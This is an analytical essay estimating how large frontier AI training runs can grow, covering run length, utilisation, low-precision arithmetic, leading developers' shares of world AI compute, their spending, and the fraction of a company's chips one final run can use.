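Instead of comparing past models, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9x a year, and at that rate a run could reasonably last 12.9 months. However, the largest of these models used only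 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gains at that size may not carry over to the frontier.

Their split between data and recipes also affects how long a run can be worthwhile, because a developer can switch to better data partway through a run more easily than it can change the model's design. If only improvements to the recipe counted as a reason to delay starting, the longest worthwhile run would last almost two years. The true figure would be lower, because the early part of the run would still have used the worse data.

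Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better algorithms are the main cause, the longest worthwhile run has become shorter. But gw argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up, by applying two years of research at once and using computing power that had sat idle after earlier attempts at larger runs failed. A one-time catch-up would give developers little reason to expect similar gains from waiting again.

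### Adding chips during a run

The simple derivation assumes that a developer buys all its chips on the first day with a fixed budget. But Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of frontier training has grown 2.4x a year, and growing budgets are another reason to wait before starting a run. Including that growth in *g* cuts the longest worthwhile run from 8.6 months to 5.3.

Epoch AI leaves budgets out because a developer can buy more chips as money comes in and add them during a run. Sevilla and colleagues showed that if algorithms did not improve, adding chips this way would completely cancel the effect of growing budgets, because the developer would have no reason to wait for more money before starting.

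Algorithms also improve, however, and a calculation added to *The longest training run* in May 2026 accounts for this. It assumes that developers can add new chips during a run but must keep the training method they chose at the start. Larger purchases later in the run put more computation into an outdated method, so growing budgets again favour a later start. With the original 2022 inputs, the longest run is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months when budgets are ignored. With Epoch AI's newer inputs and budgets growing 2.4x a year, the same formula gives 6.9 months. The 8.6-month limit is therefore probably a little too long, even if developers can add chips freely.

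### How developers choose in practice

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 Epoch AI mentorship programme, tested the theory on 95 past runs. The average run used a chip 2.54 years old that delivered about half as much speed per dollar as the best one available. Longer runs did not generally use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, as they should if developers were trading chip quality for run length. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and other researchers seldom plan around future hardware because its progress is too hard to predict.

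This is good evidence that developers do not do the calculation, but weaker evidence against the limit. The longest run in the sample lasted six months, and the study concluded that most of the theoretical limits remained plausible. Sevilla and colleagues had also anticipated the objection, arguing that when many companies start runs at different times, the one whose timing is closest to the optimum will produce the largest model, whether or not it planned to.

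The study's criticism of the hardware assumption is stronger. New chips arrive only every one to two years, so a developer that waits a few months often gets nothing better. If hardware progress is removed from the calculation and algorithms improve 3x a year, the limit on run length rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Renting lowers the limit, because a developer that needs only a small part of the rental market can wait, then train briefly on a very large number of chips. That option disappears as a run's share of the world's chips grows.

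Competition probably shortens runs more than any of this. In a reply to the study, an Epoch AI researcher said that developers mainly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold. gw estimates that only five to six months separated GPT-6.2 Astra from an OpenAI model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026. If a company wants new large models that frequently, it can train each one for longer than the gap between them only by overlapping the runs and splitting its chips among them.

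However, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, may lengthen runs because longer tasks make each training step take longer. Redwood did not expect this to happen in the short term.

### Models that continue an earlier run

A developer can release a model, keep training it and release the result as its next model. Several models can also share one period of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With either approach, the boundary between runs becomes unclear, and a longer run doesn't have to delay a release.

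Even a training run that never ended would not let training compute outgrow the hardware for long. If a developer kept training the same model on hardware whose speed grew 2.5x a year, most of the accumulated computation would be recent, because the earlier hardware was so much slower. The total would equal 1/ln 2.5, or about 1.1, years of work at the latest speed. If the speed grew 3.2x a year, the total would equal only about ten months of work at the latest speed.

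An endless run would therefore contain about as much computation as a single year on the newest hardware, and its total would grow only as fast as the hardware. Counting a whole family of models as one run could produce a one-time, severalfold increase in measured training compute compared with a three-month run.

### Utilisation

Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they lose some time to failures. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta could not train its OPT models on 128 groups of chips for more than a day or two before a fault needed manual attention.

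Epoch AI estimated the 1.1x annual rise in utilisation from only 22 models, and its 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x includes no improvement. If a run achieves 40% of its hardware's rated speed, as Pilz and colleagues assume, even perfect utilisation would multiply its compute by only 2.5. A rise of 1.1x a year would reach that limit in less than ten years. Raising utilisation to 60%, a more modest goal, would multiply compute by 1.5.

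Utilisation could also fall as runs grow, because more chips have to exchange results with one another and chip failures become more frequent. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes engineers working hard just to keep utilisation level as chips get faster and runs spread across more of them, an effort that outside measurements miss. The essay presents this as an impression, but it fits the weak trend.

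### Shorter numbers

Developers can also speed up training by using numbers with fewer bits. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit one, and chips can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on it. AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues.

Data from Pilz and colleagues give a rough idea of the gain from shorter number formats. The leading company-owned supercomputers grew 2.7x a year in 16-bit speed, but 3.0x a year when each system was measured in the fastest format its chips supported. The difference, about 1.1x a year, compounds to 1.9x over six years, close to the doubling expected from halving the length of the numbers once.

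H100e measures chips by their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is twice its 16-bit speed. A run that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore double its training compute without using a larger share of the stock. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, at about twice their 8-bit speed or more. A run that used 4-bit arithmetic could in principle exceed 100% of its chips' 8-bit rating, so the limit on utilisation applies only within a given number format.

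Developers would probably not get the whole doubling from 4-bit training. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and some parts of training need more precision. If three-quarters of the operations moved from 8 to 4 bits and ran twice as fast, the whole run would speed up 1.6x. The 4-bit operations would also be less precise, but Epoch AI's database counts an operation the same whatever its number format, so training compute could rise by more than the model benefits.

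After 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. Even on generous assumptions, the remaining gains are modest compared with growth of 5x a year. Lengthening a three-month run to 8.6 months, raising utilisation from 40% to 60% and getting a full doubling from 4-bit arithmetic would together multiply training compute by just under nine.

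## How much of the world's AI compute one company can use

A run's share of the world's compute depends on how much compute its developer has and how much of that goes into the run:

run share = company share × fraction of the company's compute in the run

The company share is the fraction of the world's stock of AI compute that one developer uses for all purposes, whether it owns the chips or rents them. If a developer uses 10% of the stock and devotes a quarter of its chips to one run, the run share is 2.5%. Even if the developer stopped all its other work, the run share could not exceed 10%.

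### The five largest users

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought. The last column divides each estimate for 2025 by the roughly 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | December 2024 (million H100e) | December 2025 (million H100e, with 90% interval) | Growth in 2025 | Share of the stock, December 2025 |
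|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5x | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8x | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7x | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0x | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0x | 4% |

OpenAI's interval lies entirely inside DeepMind's, so either could have been the largest user.

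OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time. Its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips this power could run, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and divides the power capacity by the power a server draws per chip. The biggest ambiguity is whether OpenAI counted the power for only its computing equipment or for whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks the first is much more likely. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, it had just over 1 million H100e.

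OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that would have rented 1.64 million H100e, close to the separate estimate based on power.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. This could be because it may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

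For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns. Google had bought about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. At Meta, it assigns roughly half of the running chips to the AI lab and the rest mostly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The intervals are wide because these splits are largely guesswork. SpaceXAI's total is the most certain because nearly all its chips are in two data centres, Colossus 1 and 2, whose size the company has described.

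### Using chips and owning them

The size of a company's training run depends on how much compute it controls, whether or not it owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ranking companies by ownership would put Google far ahead, with about a quarter of the world total, and OpenAI near zero.

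The difference also affects how a company can raise its share. OpenAI has to find someone willing to supply more chips. Google could raise DeepMind's share from 10% of the stock to about 21% without buying more chips, but it would have to turn away cloud customers and take chips from its search and advertising systems.

Microsoft products that run OpenAI's models are a borderline case. They may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, which makes sense here because OpenAI probably can't move those chips to training. It does count the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Anthropic's models, since Anthropic pays for them. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025.

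The five developers leave more than 60% of the operating stock to other users. Epoch AI has not tried to break down the remainder in full, but these users include the parts of Google and Meta that don't work on frontier AI, smaller developers of language models, and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others use chips to generate images and video or for biological research. China is also a large part of the remainder. AI 2027 estimated its share at 14% at the end of 2024.

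### Growing faster than the stock

The five developers' combined compute grew 4.2x in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Their share of all chips ever sold rose from 22% to 31%.

OpenAI's growth is the best documented, at around 4x in both 2024 and 2025, but even these figures are uncertain. OpenAI rounded its power figures, so 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and its power capacity could have grown by as little as 2.2x or as much as 4.3x in 2024. Rounding matters less for 2025 because the figures are larger. However, the estimate from spending gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well above the 384,000 in the table. On that basis, its compute grew only 3.2x in 2025, barely faster than the stock. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions. That seems right, but it is still not certain that OpenAI's share rose.

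The best evidence for 2026 is financial. In November, Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Customers are paying for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

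How fast a company's compute grows depends on both its spending and the price of compute. AI chips have historically become about 1.3x as cost-effective each year. If rental prices fell to match, OpenAI's compute would grow 3.9x a year on 3x the spending, and its share of a world stock growing 2.6x a year would rise 1.5x a year. If prices stayed flat, its share would rise only 1.15x a year. Anthropic's share would rise 2x a year if prices fell and 1.5x if they stayed flat.

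Compute prices have risen in 2026, and Anthropic's costs reflect the increase. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. About half went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones.

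A rough calculation suggests that this money bought Anthropic little additional share of the world's AI compute. In early 2026 the company was reportedly spending about $3 billion a quarter. Spread over its 1.19 million H100e, that is about $1.20 per H100e-hour. If its long-term compute still cost that much in the third quarter, and its short-term compute cost two to four times as much, the $9.9 billion would pay for 2.3 to 2.8 million H100e. On the earlier projection, about 29 million H100e were operating worldwide in the middle of that quarter. Anthropic's share would therefore have been 8% to 10%, compared with 7% at the end of 2025, even though its spending had more than tripled since the first quarter.

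Both companies' shares should grow faster if their planned data centres open on time. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would mean another year of roughly 4x growth in compute. OpenAI's share would then rise to about 16% of the operating stock.

### Two companies and a fifth of the stock

Epoch AI's example, in which two developers' compute grows 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x, suggests how long this can last. The developers start with a 20% share, the top of the 15% to 20% range Epoch AI gives for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years.

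The table adds two variations with the stock growing 2.6x, closer to the latest estimates.

| Year | Companies 4x, stock 3x | Part of that year's new chips they need | Companies 4x, stock 2.6x | Companies 3x, stock 2.6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 47% | 27% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 73% | 31% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | impossible | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | impossible | 41% |

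The third column shows where the difficulty would appear. A company that is gaining share has to take a larger fraction of the new chips than it holds of the old ones. The two companies add three times their existing compute in a year while the world adds twice its own, so their share of the new chips has to be 1.5 times their share of existing compute. In the first year that is 30%, and other users are hardly affected, because their compute still grows 2.75x. By the fifth year the two companies need 95% of the new chips, and everyone else's compute grows only 1.3x. In the sixth they would have to take over chips that others were already using.

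If the stock grows 2.6x a year, the companies reach that point in the fourth year. If their growth slows to 3x a year, they still have less than half of the stock after five years. The evidence for 2026 doesn't settle whether their growth is closer to 3x or 4x.

All these figures are for two companies together. In Epoch AI's version, if the two had equal shares, each would have 18% after two years and 42% after five.

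### A forecast from April 2025

In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5x a year, so the leader's compute would grow 3.4x a year. Dean used OpenAI as the example, with 5% of the world total at the end of 2024, and expected the leader to have 15% to 20% by the end of 2027.

So far, Dean has predicted the share accurately but underestimated the stock. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate, while the stock grew 3x, so OpenAI's share rose 1.5x, as Dean predicted. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 is uncertain. OpenAI had 8.7% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, close to the 9% Dean forecast for the leading company between July 2025 and February 2026. Dean expected the stock to reach 18 million H100e in 2025 and 40 million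 in 2026. It reached 20 million in 2025 and is heading for about 53 million in 2026.

Dean's spending figures have held up too. Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

The forecast did worse on individual companies. Dean expected xAI to acquire 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but at the end of the year xAI was using about half that many in total. Dean also forecast that xAI would use 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Instead, SpaceX began renting its data centres to other developers.

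The last part of the forecast, a share of 15% to 20% by the end of 2027, looks reachable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 6.3x in two years. Its compute per gigawatt rose about 1.8x between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and a similar improvement would mean its compute grows about 11x in total. The world's stock would grow 6.8x on the earlier projection. OpenAI would then have about 14% of the chips sold, or 18% of those operating. Its share would fall short of that range if its data centres opened late or the chips improved more slowly.

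### Rivals

Competition from other developers is the most obvious obstacle to one company taking most of the stock. If the five leading developers' combined compute kept growing at its 2025 rate of 4.2x a year, they would have about 60% of the operating stock at the end of 2026 and nearly all of it a year later. Some of them must slow down before then, even if one does not.

A company can also rent chips from its rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would get 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Those chips amount to about 280,000 H100e, or nearly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since agreed to rent a similar amount to Google. A developer with more chips than its customers need has good reason to rent them out, so weaker competitors may speed up the concentration of compute.

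### Other users and their contracts

Much of the world's AI compute also serves businesses that don't want to give it up. Meta says its recommendation systems have greatly increased the time people spend on its apps, and its advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year. Google expects just over half of its AI compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Cloud customers often sign contracts of about five years, during which higher bidders can't take their chips.

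Contracts for existing chips cover a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. If the stock grows 2.6x a year, today's chips will make up 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. Reservations for chips not yet made matter more, and the leading developers are well placed to secure them. Fortune reported that in April 2026 Anthropic signed deals for 5 gigawatts of capacity with Google and Broadcom and for up to 5 more with Amazon.

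### The price of a larger share

A company that wants a bigger share sooner than its long-term contracts allow has to outbid other users, which raises the price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough computing capacity to meet demand, despite record investment.

The SpaceX contracts show how large the premium can be. In August 2025, typical long-term contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That comes to $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. An analyst had told Fortune that the deal might bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, about what Colossus 1 alone would earn at the 2025 prices.

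Such prices are hard to sustain. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the premium to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss may be temporary, because Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as new data centres open. But it shows that the company couldn't have bought a much larger share of the world's AI compute at once without losing much more money.

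Over a longer period, how much compute one company can use depends on whether investors will pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Later filings partly support this. Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion under its commitments, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030.

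Even that is far less than 4x annual growth would require. The commitments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year, and if its recent trend continued, it would be spending more than $600 billion a year by late 2028. Its suppliers are also taking on some of the risk. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a company that will lease $63 billion of Broadcom's chips to Anthropic, and Broadcom promised to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

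### National divisions

No American developer can use the whole world's stock, because some of it is in China and serves Chinese companies. AI 2027 projected that China's share would stay at about 13% through 2027. The same division limits Chinese developers much more. US export controls restrict which chips they can buy, and Chinese chipmakers haven't filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

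Smuggling brings some chips into China, but probably too few to make much difference. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 to $30,000 per H100e, $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 to 120,000 H100e, or about half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

If China keeps 13% of the stock and other companies, in the US and elsewhere, keep the 22% that Dean expected them to have at the end of 2027, about 65% is left for the leading American developers. Split equally, that would give five competitors 13% each, or two competitors a little under a third each. The leader could therefore have around 20% while several strong rivals keep competing, but a share much above a third would probably require its closest rival to stop competing or start renting out its chips.

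## How much of a company's compute one run can take

A company with 20% of the world's AI compute would have to shut down its products and the rest of its research to put all of that compute into one training run. In practice, the company gives a run the chips it can spare from other work.

Serving customers, including free users, takes a large part of any successful developer's chips. Employees also use the company's models, often to write code. Researchers need chips for experiments that test ideas on small models before trying them on a large one. They also use chips to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, and to train smaller products and some models that the company never releases. The final run, which produces a released model, includes pretraining and the later stages, known as post-training.

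### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

The best public breakdown of a company's compute spending comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI put its spending for the year at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of an expense it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the full expense for 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

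It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest run was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year and 7% of its total compute spending.

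The inputs are rough, but large errors in them would not change the conclusion. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending. Final runs made up only about a sixth of the $3 billion that OpenAI called training, so most of that money must have gone to preparatory runs, unreleased models and other work.

Two smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the method to MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax's higher figure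 fits this expectation.

These percentages are shares of spending, which is roughly proportional to the time chips are reserved. Final runs make up a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Reserved time is the better measure of how much of a company's compute one run can take, since a chip reserved for an experiment is unavailable to the final run even when idle.

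### Research and customers since 2025

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas R&D had taken a much larger share the year before. If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, they used only about 5% of its total compute. A separate Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's profits assumed that 40% of its compute went to inference. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts R&D at about 60%.

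No major developer has published such a split for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for the first half of the year, alongside revenue of $16.286 billion. But Anthropic's costs include both training and serving customers, as Lorica points out in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls for regulators to make the company disclose more about its operations.

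The totals put rough bounds on R&D's share of Anthropic's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference compute for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 its total compute bill was 55 cents per dollar of revenue, so inference must have cost less per dollar than in 2025. Inference would have been 73% of the bill at 40 cents per dollar and 36% at 20 cents. R&D could therefore have had between about a quarter and two-thirds of the compute.

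Other uses of compute are growing quickly. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be rising much faster than supply capacity, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 newsletter. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace can't last long, since it would mean growth of about 4,000x in a year, but after even a few more doublings, internal use could compete seriously for chips.

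### Concentrating chips for a few months

A company's final runs can take a small part of its compute over a year and a much larger part while they are in progress. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 trained from about May to September 2024. The middle of its ranges is roughly 63,000 H100s for four months. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e to 384,000 during the year, so it probably had around 200,000 in the summer. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied about a third of the company's chips, or 20% to 50% across the range of cluster sizes. (The estimate based on OpenAI's spending puts its fleet at the end of 2024 about 1.3 times as high. If the same was true in the summer, these figures would be about a quarter lower.)

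xAI concentrated its chips at least as much. A three-month run for Grok 4 needed about 112,000 H100e, and the company had perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 at the time. That is 37% to 56% of its fleet. xAI had less reason than OpenAI to hold chips back, since it had far fewer customers to serve.

The least disruptive way to free up chips is to train on new ones before customers start to depend on them. Suppose a company's fleet grows 4x a year and every new chip spends its first four months on training. Chips less than four months old then make up 1 − 4^(−1/3), or 37%, of the fleet. The number of remaining chips also grows 4x a year, with a four-month lag, so other work keeps expanding. If the fleet grew only 2.5x a year, the same policy would free up 26% of it. Slower growth therefore limits both the total number of chips and the share a company can easily devote to a large run.

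According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 is training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore reclaim the rented chips for its own training run within about three months, if it were willing to lose the rent.

A company can also postpone experiments, limit free use of its products or rent extra chips for a short time. Companies with fewer chips need to do more of this. The 5x trend implies a run using about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2026. That would take about 16% of OpenAI's chips if its fleet quadruples this year as planned, but 40% to 48% of the chips Anthropic probably had in the third quarter.

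### What the company gives up

Running 1.1 million H100e for three months takes about 2.4 billion H100e-hours. That would cost $3.1 billion to $3.8 billion at the long-term rental prices of 2025, or almost $11 billion at the $4.50 an hour that Google is paying SpaceX.

If the chips would otherwise serve customers, the company could lose more in sales than the chips cost to rent. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lorica. If half of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $4.16, and moving $1 billion of compute from customers to training would lose around $4 billion in revenue. In practice the loss should be smaller, because a company would cut its least valuable uses first and could make customers wait for work that isn't urgent. But customers who leave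 for a competitor may not return when the run ends.

The harm to research is harder to measure. Companies use experiments to learn how to make the next run worthwhile, so cancelling them to enlarge the current run may lead to a worse model later. A failed large run is also much more expensive than a failed small one. These are good reasons for developers to keep using most of their R&D compute for other work, even when they have enough for a bigger final run.

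### GPT-5, a smaller run at a growing company

OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though it had much more compute by then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to teach models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training unusually valuable.

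Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more high-quality tasks to train on and more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI chose not to wait. It improved a smaller model as much as it could and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute budget still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more in total to develop than its predecessor.

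GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about 5x a year. Some of these runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce models clearly better than their competitors. A company that cares mainly about performance may therefore put off its largest possible run for a while.

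Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of a model's pretraining compute would match it in eight months. From then on, making post-training much bigger would mean making the whole run much bigger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it warned that shortages of good data and training tasks could prevent this.

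GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is consistent with a return to larger pretraining runs, but better data or algorithms could also have caused it.

### Percentages of different things

Several published forecasts include a limit on the size of the largest run, but they express it as a percentage of different totals.

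In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might have 33% of the power capacity of US AI data centres. It thought the company could devote as much as 80% of that share to training when a large run began. Together, these give 26% of US capacity, or about 8 of the 30 gigawatts Epoch projected for 2030. If the US has 50 of every 60 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, as AI 2027 projects for 2027, that is about 22% of the world's total.

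The study bases the 80% on its suggestion that a company should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If training compute grows 4x a year, a company that used one unit to train last year's model now needs one unit to run it and four to train the next, so training takes 80% of the total. If training compute grew only 2.5x a year, training's share would be 71%.

This reasoning leaves no room for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. It also implies that inference takes only a fifth of a company's compute, whereas at OpenAI it took 40% to 50% in 2025. An 80% share is more believable as a brief peak at a company with few customers. The 33% company share is also high, since OpenAI had 11% of the operating stock at the end of 2025.

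In AI 2027's compute forecast, Dean assumed that training takes 40% of the leading company's compute until the end of 2026, and only 20% by the last quarter of 2027. Multiplying these percentages by the company's share of the world's compute gives the following shares of world compute for the training runs in the scenario.

| Model in the scenario | Training period | Company's share of world compute | Training's share of the company's compute | Share of world compute |
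|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

The run share in this forecast peaks at 5% and then falls, even though the company's share keeps rising. Dean expected AI systems to do more and more of the research in 2027, which would make experiments the best use of extra chips. In the forecast, experiments grow from 6% of the company's compute in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Dean calls this part of the work a best guess, and it depends on the scenario's very fast progress. But OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows that a company can prefer experiments even without automating its research.

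Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a different quantity, the largest model share, to forecast how many models would exceed the size thresholds in AI regulations. This share is the training compute of the year's largest model divided by the training compute of all models released that year. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the total in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022 and GPT-4o for about 10% in 2024. For future years, they assumed a range of 5% to 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%.

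The largest model share is a fraction of the compute used to train released models, which excludes inference, experiments and unreleased models, so even a 50% share is far less than half of the world's AI compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, so a largest model share of 5% to 50% is 2% to 20% of a year's AI compute. A four-month run uses that compute in a third of the year, so it would occupy about 6% to 60% of the stock while it lasted.

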